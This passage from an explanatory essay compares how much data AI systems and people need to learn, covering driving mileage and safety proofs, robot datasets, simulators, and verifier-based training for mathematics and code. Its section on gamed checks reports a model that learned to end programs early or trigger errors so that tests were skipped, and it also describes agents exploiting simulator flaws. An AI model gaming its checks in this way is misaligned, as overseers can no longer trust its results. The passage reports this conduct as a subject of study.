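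Gwern suggests that ordinary training settles on the nearest solution that works, which tends to rely on memorised facts and statistical shortcuts that need precisely set weights. A network that changes its weights in large steps would keep jumping out of such solutions, which he calls catapulting. It would settle only where many different weight settings give the same answers, as they do for simple, general rules. The network would have to be enormous to have room for these jumps, and it would perform badly and remember little for most of its training. He thinks this resembles childhood, including the way adults forget nearly all of it.

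Researchers could test the idea by training a network of several trillion weights for relatively few steps, with step sizes that repeatedly rise and fall. Kim and colleagues' results slightly support it, since larger networks did better once weight decay was strong enough. But they estimated that the amount of text needed could be cut at most fivefold, and Gwern's idea requires a cut closer to a hundred-thousandfold.

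Byrnes thinks the brain uses a kind of learning algorithm that AI researchers haven't found yet, one that builds a model of the world, plans within it and keeps learning throughout life. He guesses that the right algorithm could train a system to human level on one gaming graphics card. Teenagers learn to drive in about 30 hours, and he argues that no existing algorithm could do the same after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books. If one could, he says, somebody would already have used it, because that would be much easier than what self-driving companies do now.

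Others reply that known ingredients, such as learned models like Dreamer's, may be enough if combined at a large scale, and that these usually save data by using more computing power. Gwern adds that the learning rules researchers have proposed for the brain perform no better than the standard method for training networks, and that the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain with no obvious new mechanism. The poor performance of those rules counts only against the ones proposed so far, so Byrnes's algorithm could still exist. But the child's efficiency isn't strong evidence for it, because inheritance, earlier learning and brain size could explain an unknown share of that efficiency.

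### Why trained models still need more examples than adults

Inheritance and childhood explain less of the human advantage when we compare an educated adult with a trained model, because the model has also learned a great deal already. Both should need to learn only the parts of a new skill that they lack. Yet only the model needs the hundreds of expert demonstrations and repeated attempts that Patel described.

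Some of the difference is in how much information the learner gets from each attempt. A model that is told only whether it passed gets at most one bit. A student who makes a mistake can ask a teacher which line is wrong, and a 50-token explanation, at three bits per token, carries about 150 bits.

Companies may also hold software to a higher standard than a new employee. A new bookkeeper can start work while getting one entry in ten wrong, because a colleague checks the work. A company selling an automatic bookkeeper to thousands of firms might need it to get no more than one entry in a thousand wrong, and by the Occam bound that takes a hundred times as many examples.

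The gap is much smaller when a model can learn by reading, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did with Kalamang. A model can also often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing it once. But this learning lasts only while the text is in the model's context, whereas the human translator still knew some Kalamang after closing the book. To give a model lasting knowledge, engineers have to change its weights, which takes many examples.

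## Driving and robot handling: experience that must be collected

For physical skills, people have to produce many of the training examples one at a time. Recording a robot as it folds a shirt takes as long as folding the shirt, and it requires the robot and usually someone to steer it. A million one-minute recordings would take almost 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person, whereas AlphaZero played a million games of chess in 12 minutes.

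The web has an enormous number of videos of people cooking and cleaning, but they don't show how hard a hand squeezed or how far each joint turned, which a robot has to get right. Engineers mostly collect this data by teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot's arms remotely while a computer records the camera images and every movement. TWIML AI's *π0* (2025), an interview with the Berkeley researcher Sergey Levine, describes how his company, Physical Intelligence, collects data this way. In his 2026 talk *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, Levine notes that most robot-learning systems still depend mainly on such demonstrations.

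Driving data is easier to collect than robot handling data because people already drive, and their cars can record the road along with how they steer and use the pedals.

### Miles on the road

A teenager, who already knows what pedestrians are and roughly what they will do, learns to drive in about 30 hours. At 30 miles an hour, that is 900 miles. By June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, about 300,000 times as far.

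Most of those miles came after Waymo's cars could already drive, so they don't measure how much experience the cars needed to learn. A better figure is the roughly 20 million miles Waymo had driven on public roads by early 2020, mostly with a person ready to take over. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix later that year. Twenty million miles is about 22,000 times the teenager's practice, not counting the billions of miles Waymo had driven in simulation. Even this figure is too high, because engineers used many of those miles to check the cars.

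Tesla has far more miles, but a person still has to supervise its customers' cars throughout. Customers had driven 18.0 billion miles with its Full Self-Driving software by late November 2026, about 7.2 billion of them in cities, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Electrek recounts that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, once indicated that six billion miles would be enough to do without supervision and later raised the figure to ten billion, but the cars have now passed both. Tesla says it may let customers' cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only as part of its robotaxi network and in the areas that network already covers, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026).

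The 18 billion miles overstate the size of the training set. The counter adds up trip distances that cars report when they park, including miles driven on old versions of the software. Most of the miles were uneventful, and a system that already handles an empty road learns almost nothing from another hour on one. The comparison with Waymo also can't isolate the effect of data, because the two companies differ in too many other ways. Waymo's cars, for example, carry laser sensors and rely on detailed maps. Still, Musk's thresholds are a useful warning against predicting a skill from a count of examples.

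### Proving that a car is safe

Deaths are so rare that it can take more driving to show that a car is safe than to teach it to drive. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how much more for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If a driverless fleet had the same death rate r per mile, its chance of going n miles without a death would be (1 − r)^n, or roughly e^(−rn). Setting that chance to 5% gives

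n = ln 20 / r = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet that drives about 275 million miles without a death has shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no worse than 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes much more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with the human rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, over which it would be involved in 96 deaths. The required distance also grows as human drivers become safer. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost the same as in 2013. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026)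 gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the required death-free distance to 303 million miles.

The training data do not have to cover these enormous distances. The calculation that produces them is the one behind the Occam bound, with a single candidate rule to test instead of 2^k. A learner that started with no knowledge and found out only whether each mile ended in a death would need about 64 million miles for every bit of the rule. People learning to drive also get information from common events, such as near misses, a passenger's gasp or the sight of another driver braking early. The amount of data needed for learning therefore depends on what else the learner can observe, whereas the amount needed for proof depends on how rare the failure is.

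Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the first of RAND's distances, but they have not been free of deaths. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the others. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to test deaths separately, so it compares more common outcomes. The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025. It found significantly fewer injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious-injury crashes than human drivers have on similar roads. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% rarer (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

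Waymo's own update to June 2026 uses the same method on almost five times the distance. It reports three crashes causing serious injury or death, where average human drivers would have had about 58, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer, so the estimate has barely changed as the mileage has grown.

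An independent check found a similar but less favorable result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, an institute funded by American car insurers, covers about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco the reduction in all reportable crashes was only 35%, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, though the Austin sample was small.

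Both comparisons use an average for human drivers that includes drunk and drowsy ones, so they don't establish that Waymo does better than a sober, attentive driver. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow. The cars can also request guidance from remote staff in unusual situations, so people still handle some of the cases with the fewest examples.

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. TecnoAndroid (2026) reports that the company counted 3.1 million miles without a driver and no injuries between January and October 2026. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. If that estimate is right, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of having none. But the estimate may be too high, because Tesla's robotaxis drive mainly on slower and simpler routes. Electrek counts 14 reported crashes of any severity in the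 Austin fleet's first 800,000 miles or so, about four times the human rate. Tesla announced 10 million robotaxi miles on 2 December, but Kothari (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, points out that this may include supervised driving.

Testers can shorten the wait by staging dangerous situations. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, a free driving system, this way in simulation and on a test track in Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 abilities tested. Its crash rate was about one every 330 miles, which is roughly a thousand times the human rate and high enough to detect without millions of miles of driving.

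### Robot datasets and unfamiliar homes

Robots have had far less opportunity than cars to collect experience. DROID, a dataset that a group of university laboratories released in 2024, contains 350 hours of data and took 50 people a year to collect. In 2025 the Chinese company AgiBot reported collecting more than a million demonstrations from about a hundred robots, just under 3,000 hours in all. Physical Intelligence had already trained its first general model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of data.

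In November 2025, the American company Generalist AI said it had trained its GEN-0 models on 270,000 hours of people and robots handling real objects, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. By the age of 12, a child has been awake for about 55,000 hours, a fifth of that total. Generalist found that the error in predicting the next movement fell along a smooth curve as the training data grew, as it does for text. In both cases, though, prediction error doesn't measure how often the model completes a task.

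Lin, Hu and colleagues measured success directly in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of simple tasks, such as pouring water and putting a computer mouse in its place, varying the number of rooms, objects and demonstrations. They then tested the trained robots more than 15,000 times. Performance in new rooms with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of training rooms and objects, but repeating a demonstration in the same room soon stopped helping. Guided by this result, four people spent one afternoon collecting demonstrations of two tasks in many places. The robots trained on this data succeeded about 90% of the time in new rooms with new objects.

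A million demonstrations from one laboratory may be less useful than a few thousand from ordinary kitchens. Physical Intelligence reached a similar conclusion with longer chores in 2025. Its π0.5 model trained on about 400 hours of data from wheeled robots working in roughly a hundred homes, along with a much larger mixture of web data and recordings from other robots. The company sent robots into homes that were not in the training data and had them put dishes in the sink or clothes in a basket. The more homes the model had trained on, the better it did in new ones. With about a hundred training homes, it performed nearly as well as a version trained on data from the test homes.

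That is a striking result for 400 hours, about as much practice as 13 learner drivers get in total. The housework itself was less impressive. The robots still made mistakes, and the company's main score gave credit for partly finished chores. Even with a 90% success rate, a robot handling 200 objects a day would get 20 wrong. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for road deaths.

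### How much other experience is worth

Most robot models, including π0.5, start from a network pretrained on text and images from the web. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much data such a head start saves. They trained language models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on computer code in the Python language, and compared them with models of the same size that had seen only Python. The extra Python that the second kind of model needed to reach the same loss is the "effective data transferred". For small fine-tuning sets, it followed

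D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_T is the data transferred, D_F is the fine-tuning data and N is the number of weights. The constant k and the exponent α depend on how close the two kinds of data are. For text and Python, counted in characters, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For example, for a model with 100 million weights and a million characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 250 million characters, so earlier training on text made each character of Python worth about 250. With ten million characters, each is worth only about 39, because D_T grows much more slowly than D_F. Pretraining therefore saves most when examples are scarcest. Making the model ten times larger helped about as much as having a hundred times more Python.

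These constants apply to code and may not hold for robots. Robot researchers usually report the change in success rate instead, which is harder to convert into hours saved. In 2023 Google DeepMind tested this kind of transfer with RT-2, a model that takes camera images and an instruction and returns movements. A version with five billion weights succeeded on 9% of tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms when it was trained on robot data alone. When the same network started from web pretraining and kept training on web data alongside the robot data, it succeeded on 44%. The model couldn't learn how to move an arm from the web data, but it could learn what many objects look like, so it no longer had to learn that from demonstrations.

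Robots can also learn from the experience of robots with different bodies. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. It tested one robot on skills that appeared only in the recordings of another. The RT-2 model succeeded 27% of the time without the pooled data and 76% with it. Removing the recordings of the robot that had demonstrated those skills lowered the success rate to 43%. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could make a humanoid do tasks that only a two-armed tabletop robot had performed in the model's training data.

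Human video is the most attractive source, since people can produce it cheaply and in every kind of home. Kareer and colleagues at Physical Intelligence tested it in 2025 by fitting people with cameras and recording them as they performed variations of a task that the robot data didn't include, such as working in a new room or sorting objects in a new way. Adding these recordings nearly doubled the robots' performance on those variations. But models gained almost nothing from the human recordings unless they had first trained on data from a wide range of robots and places.

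### Simulators and their errors

Simulation should help most with events that are too rare or too dangerous to collect. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported billions of simulated miles and nearly 200 million real driverless miles. A company spokeswoman told Transport Topics that traditional driving simulators depend on what the cars have recorded on the road. Waymo's newer simulator builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos to generate scenes. The simulator can continue a real recording with, for example, a car coming the wrong way. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* (2026), Waymo says this lets it explore situations that its cars have never encountered.

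The extra information comes from the videos, so this too is a form of transfer. It may well teach a car to recognise a vehicle in the wrong lane. But a generated vehicle that looks realistic may not skid as a real one would.

Training can exploit a simulator's errors, as it can those of a learned model of a game, and even small errors can do great damage. Suppose a simulator contains a thousand ways of gripping a cup, all equally good in reality, and misjudges each by a random amount. Training will pick the grip with the highest simulated score, which is the one the simulator overrates most. If the errors follow a bell curve, that score will on average be too high by more than three times the typical error. Searching through more grips increases the overestimate, so more practice in a faulty simulator can lead a robot further astray.

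In 2019, OpenAI trained simulated players at hide-and-seek in a room full of boxes and ramps. Some seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and fly into the air, while some hiders learned to push the ramps out of the simulated world. Both tricks relied on flaws in how the simulator handled contact between objects, so neither would work in a real room.

The usual remedy is to vary the simulator's physics at random, changing friction, weight and size between attempts, so that the robot can't succeed every time by exploiting the same error. The same year, OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube, with about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A separate program worked out which faces to turn. The real hand succeeded 60% of the time on cubes that needed 15 rotations and 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles. This was remarkable for a hand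 that had never practised on a real cube, but unreliable given so much simulated practice.

Robots have had much more success learning to walk than learning to handle objects. In 2020 Lee and colleagues trained a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, and it then crossed mud, snow and rubble that the simulator had not included. Walking mostly requires a leg to push against the ground and recover when it slips, while a hand's grip on a wet plate, tangled cable or half-open bag depends on the details of each contact.

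### Levine's case for the real thing

Levine thinks the search for substitutes for real robot data is mostly a mistake. In *Sporks of AGI* (2025), he considers simulation, human video and hand-held grippers, which people use to record demonstrations without a robot. He compares these substitutes to sporks, which work poorly as both spoons and forks. He argues that each one teaches a model only behaviours that appear in the substitute data, work on the real robot and look the same to the model in both settings. A stronger model detects more differences between the settings, so fewer behaviours meet all three conditions.

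Engineers can hide the differences, for instance by editing the person's arm out of a video, but this also hides information the model could have used. Levine thinks it takes away much of the benefit of a powerful model. He still sees a use for the substitutes once a model has broad experience of real robots. It can then learn from a video much as a tennis player learns from watching a match, because it can account for how the person's body differs from the robot's. Levine reported that readers who called his argument obvious were evenly split over whether it was obviously right or obviously wrong.

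One of the sceptics, who works on language models, replied under Levine's essay that everybody agrees real practice is best and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs. Tennis players learn most of their strokes in drills and then move on to real opponents. The best evidence for this reply is the study by Lin, Hu and colleagues, who collected their demonstrations with hand-held grippers and used no robots until the tests. The robots still succeeded about 90% of the time in new places. However, the tasks were short, and the robot used the same gripper as the people, so there was little difference between human and robot for a model to detect.

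Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about stronger models more directly. They trained a robot to push a T-shaped block into position, using a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. Simulated data helped a great deal when real data were scarce, but the gains then reached a plateau that only more real data could raise. The best-performing networks could distinguish simulation from reality, and they still learned from both.

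The human-video experiment by Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, also counts against this part of his argument, since the models with the widest experience gained most from videos of people. But it supports his main practical claim that the real robot data have to come first. Levine has a commercial interest in that claim, because the company aims, as he told Patel, to build models that could control any robot to do any task, and it has invested heavily in collecting the data. The results so far suggest that he is right to treat substitutes as a supplement but too pessimistic about how much they can achieve on simple tasks.

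The supply of physical examples is small today but not fixed. At the rate Generalist claimed in 2025, one company would add more than half a million hours of data a year. Collecting data would become much cheaper if robots could gather it while doing useful work, the subject of Levine's 2026 talk. Tesla could collect billions of miles because people buy cars for other reasons and do the difficult driving themselves. A household robot that can't yet do the housework has few buyers, so for now companies have to pay for most of its practice.

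## Mathematics and programming: examples that machines can check

Practice in mathematics and programming takes far less time and supervision than practice with a robot. A computer can check a fully written-out proof or run a program against its tests, often in seconds, so a model can make millions of attempts without a person checking them. Hobson and his critics were already arguing in 2022 about how much such practice could make up for a shortage of human examples.

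### A prediction about 240 problems

Their test case was the Putnam, a yearly competition in which North American undergraduates attempt twelve hard problems, most of which require a proof. Zoellner said he would be mildly surprised if a large enough language model couldn't solve all the past problems. Hobson counted twelve problems a year for twenty years. "You can't train a neural net to do much with just 240 examples," he replied, though he didn't doubt that a billion similar problems with answers would be enough for a perfect score.

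The Occam bound bears him out on the 240. If the learner may be wrong one time in ten and must succeed 99 times in 100, the longest rule that 240 examples are sure to teach has

k = (240 × 0.1 − ln 100) / ln 2 ≈ 28 bits

A computer uses about that many bits to store three or four letters. Hobson's count was low, since PutnamBench, a collection of past problems translated for proof-checking software, has 672 problems. But even 672 examples are only enough to guarantee learning a rule of up to 90 bits.

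The bound assumes that the learner starts with no relevant knowledge, but Hobson acknowledged that it might have some. He thought a system might get very good at formal proofs through something like self-play, and might learn how these relate to ordinary mathematics from papers scraped off the web. Fine-tuning on Putnam-like problems could then be enough for it to solve them. He wasn't sure that anyone would get such a system to work.

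### What AI has scored since

On 6 December 2025, 4,329 students sat the Putnam. The top score was 110 out of 120 and the median was 2, according to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*. The company Axiom received the problems from an official proctor as each half began. Its program AxiomProver solved eight of the twelve before the exam ended and the other four later, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). The problems were new that day, so the program can't have memorised the solutions.

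Other systems soon did about as well. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that the free system Numina-Lean-Agent solved all twelve problems and ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, Baudart and Lelarge (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, solved ten using a different proof checker.

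AI systems solved the older problems just as quickly. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces a January 2026 ranking in which DeepSeek-R1, released a year earlier, had solved one of the 672 problems with a single attempt at each. Aleph Prover had solved 668, at an average cost of $68 a problem. Its developer, Logical Intelligence, now claims in *Aleph prover* that it has solved all 672.

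FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems from Epoch AI, is harder. Its top level, Tier 4, has research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

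Hobson was right that 240 examples are far too few to learn from directly, but he was too doubtful about the alternative he described, which turned out to be close to what worked.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks that every step follows from the ones before. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how its developers built it.

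1. They pretrained a network with 3 billion weights on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, going over the material roughly 50 times.
2. They fine-tuned it on about 300,000 single proof steps from Mathlib, a library of proofs that people have written in Lean.
3. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand. A version of Google's Gemini learned from these, and later from those of its own translations that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to an expert's. It then turned about a million problems in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.
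4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, searching through possible steps much as AlphaZero searches through moves. Lean checked the results, and the network trained on the successes. One training example in ten still came from Mathlib.
5. Faced with a hard new problem, the system wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions, and practised on those before trying the original again.

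The third step was necessary because a mathematician needs a supply of different problems, whereas every game of chess starts from the same position. The translations were often wrong, with the translator getting 60% right in a test on 50 Olympiad problems and 64% on 50 Putnam problems. These errors did little harm in training, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem.

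The eighty million statements were less than a tenth of the billion Hobson asked for, and they had no solutions attached. Producing them and practising on them took about 180,000 days of computing on Google's AI chips. AlphaProof solved 28% of the Putnam problems kept out of its training when it had two minutes on one chip for each problem, and 56% when it had 500 chip-days for each.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems by hand, and AlphaProof took two to three days on each one it solved.

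Far fewer problems can also be useful. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes ABEL, a system that matched the best provers of its time after reinforcement learning on only 244 formal statements. However, those provers could solve only a handful of Putnam problems, and ABEL also started from a pretrained model.

More recent systems often need no special training in Lean. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 128 tries at each of the 2025 Putnam problems, and it proved none. They then put the same model inside a program that shows it Lean's error messages and lets it revise. If the model still fails, it proposes several smaller statements (lemmas). Lean checks that the lemmas together would prove the result, and the model works on them one at a time, keeping whatever it has proved. Inside this program, the model solved all twelve problems.

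A model needs far fewer attempts to prove a theorem when each step can be checked separately. Suppose a proof needs 20 lemmas, and the model gets each one right half the time. It would write the whole proof correctly about once in a million tries. If Lean checks each lemma separately, the model can retry only the ones that fail, and it needs about 40 attempts at individual lemmas in total.

### DeepSeek-R1

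Most reasoning models learn from a cruder check. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against tests, and ignores the model's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method.

They first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, starting from a pretrained model and showing it no worked solutions. At each training step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program gave each attempt a reward r, mainly for a correct answer, and compared it with the other attempts at the same question:

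A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its A is about +3.9 and the A of each failure is about −0.26. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that question.

After 10,400 training steps, or 5.3 million attempts, the model's score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. It had also begun to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Both skills presumably came from pretraining, but nobody had shown the model when to use them.

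R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To produce the final R1, DeepSeek started again with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and another round of reinforcement learning. It then collected about 600,000 of the model's correct attempts, added about 200,000 examples of other kinds of writing, fine-tuned on the mixture, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The model therefore generated most of the reasoning examples, but people supplied the questions, the answers, and the trillions of tokens of pretraining text that made some of the first attempts succeed.

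### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already specialised in mathematics, on just one problem. With the best single problem, its score on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems. Its average over six tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Another problem, about how fast the wind must blow to put a certain pressure on a sail, also worked well on its own.

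Training on one problem still took more than a million attempts, 1,024 at every step. The model almost always answered it correctly by the hundredth step, yet its scores on other problems kept rising for over a thousand more steps. Late in training, its reasoning about the sail problem turned into gibberish in several languages, while its answers to test questions stayed readable. Wang and colleagues had used a training run on the full set to pick both problems, but nearly every other problem they tried also raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more.

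The model can't have learned much mathematics from the wind question. The question's answer, 12.8, has three digits, so it supplies about ten bits of outside information. It is also slightly wrong, since the exact value rounds to 12.7, which the untrained model already gave in 58% of its attempts. Part of the gain came from the model learning to present its answers in the expected form. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only variety in the model's output, not correctness, the score still rose by 27 points.

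Two later studies suggest that Qwen models are a special case. Shao and colleagues (2025) gave a larger Qwen model random rewards, and its MATH500 score rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Wu and colleagues (2025) gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time, so the test was probably in its pretraining data. Wang and colleagues also improved a model from Meta's Llama family, but their main result is still better evidence of how much ability the Qwen model already had than of how much a model can learn from one example.

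### New ability or latent ability

Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that this is true of reinforcement learning with verifiers generally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* they gave models k attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both were given dozens or hundreds.

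Suppose, as an example of how that could happen, that a test has two problems and the original model solves each of them one time in ten. After training, it solves the first nine times in ten and never solves the second. Its expected score with a single attempt has risen from 10% to 45%. With a hundred attempts, though, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, and the trained model only one. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training made models more reliable on problems they could already solve but somewhat narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all. By contrast, models trained on a stronger model's solutions did learn to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

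Some researchers dispute the measurement. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound, and the trained models then stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. A group at the chip company Nvidia (Liu and colleagues, 2025) thought earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a model for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems. The trained model succeeded every time on some logic puzzles that the original never solved in any number of attempts tested.

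AlphaProof's training record suggests the same. The finished system solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with a short search of 300 simulations, and earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly longer searches. The question remains open. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) has a subtitle that credits reinforcement learning with a few decisions the original model would not make.

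The two sides are partly describing different amounts of training. A solution that a model would find once in ten million attempts is latent in some sense, but no practical amount of sampling will find it. Training can reach it in stages if practice on easier problems first raises the success rate on harder ones. AlphaProof practised this way, favouring problems that it solved only some of the time. A short run on a few thousand similar problems doesn't have these stages, and Yue and colleagues are probably right about such runs. For a skill that pretraining hardly covered, training has to start with easier problems or the expert demonstrations that Patel described.

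### Training on unchecked output

A model can also train on its own unchecked output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write replacement text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Each generation predicted real articles worse than the last. By the ninth, a passage about medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

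When each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. If a word makes up one in a thousand of the words a model writes, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in the next 1,000. A new model that learns only from those 1,000 words will never use it, and neither will any later model. Each generation also adds its own mistakes to those it inherited.

Keeping some real data largely prevents this. In the same experiments, models that retained a tenth of the original text at every generation got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) worked out the difference for a simple statistical model. If the first generation has error e and each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n × e, which grows without limit. If the new data are added to everything that came before, it is

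e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65e. Companies don't normally throw away their human text, so they are closer to the second case.

A verifier keeps incorrect examples out of the training data. A proof that Lean accepts is valid whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model can train on a hundred generations of such proofs without picking up errors of logic. It could still end up with too narrow a range of methods, which a checker would not detect. AlphaProof consistently drew a tenth of its training data from Mathlib, a library of human-written proofs, and this may have helped keep its methods varied.

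More recent work on ordinary text also favours mixtures. Kang and colleagues (2025) trained over a thousand models and found that a mixture of about one-third rewritten text and two-thirds real text worked much better than rewritten text alone. That share of rewritten text is close to the 32% that Roberts and colleagues arrived at for general web pages. In September 2026, Forethought reported that purely machine-made training data still often does worse than a mixture with some human writing. Mathematics and code were the exception in Roberts and colleagues' experiments.

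### Flawed tests and gamed checks

A training method that depends on a check is limited by the check's accuracy, and small errors matter most on hard problems. Suppose a test passes every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones, and the model trains on the answers that pass. On problems the model gets right half the time, 99% of those answers are correct. On problems it gets right one time in a hundred, only about half are.

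Other tests reject correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repairs to real software, and found that at least 59% had such tests, The Decoder reported. Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath.

Reinforcement learning also tends to find any way of passing a check that is easier than doing the task. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that, while training on programming tasks, learned to end the program before all the tests had run, or to raise an error that made the testing software skip them. Either trick worked on every task. Proof checkers are harder to fool, but Hubert and colleagues still ran each of AlphaProof's proofs through a separate copy of Lean and confirmed that the proof relied only on the three standard axioms.

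Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit of miniF2F, a widely used set of school competition problems, which found systematic mismatches between the Lean statements and the originals. Translation can also make a problem easier. A student asked for the largest possible value of a quantity has to find that value first, but the formal version often includes the answer and requires only a proof. *Discover and Prove* (2026) tested a system that had to find such answers itself, and the system solved 19 of the PutnamBench problems that require one. The paper claims this is the first public result under that rule, so the systems with nearly perfect scores were apparently given the answers.

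Hobson had expected that turning a vague question into a formal one would be the hard part, and in research mathematics it still is. *AIProver* (2026) tested models on translating 771 pieces of research mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.4% of Claude Opus 5's translations, but only 23.1% also passed a semantic check.

A formal proof can be very long even when the mathematics is clear. Axiom's mathematicians could sketch the solution to one Putnam problem in a couple of paragraphs, but AxiomProver's Lean proof runs to 2,054 lines and took more than eight hours to produce. Giving a model the argument doesn't help much. Kung and colleagues asked Gemini to translate correct proofs from ordinary language into Lean. With 128 tries at each problem, it solved no more of them than when it had to find the proofs itself.

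### Tasks without a verifier

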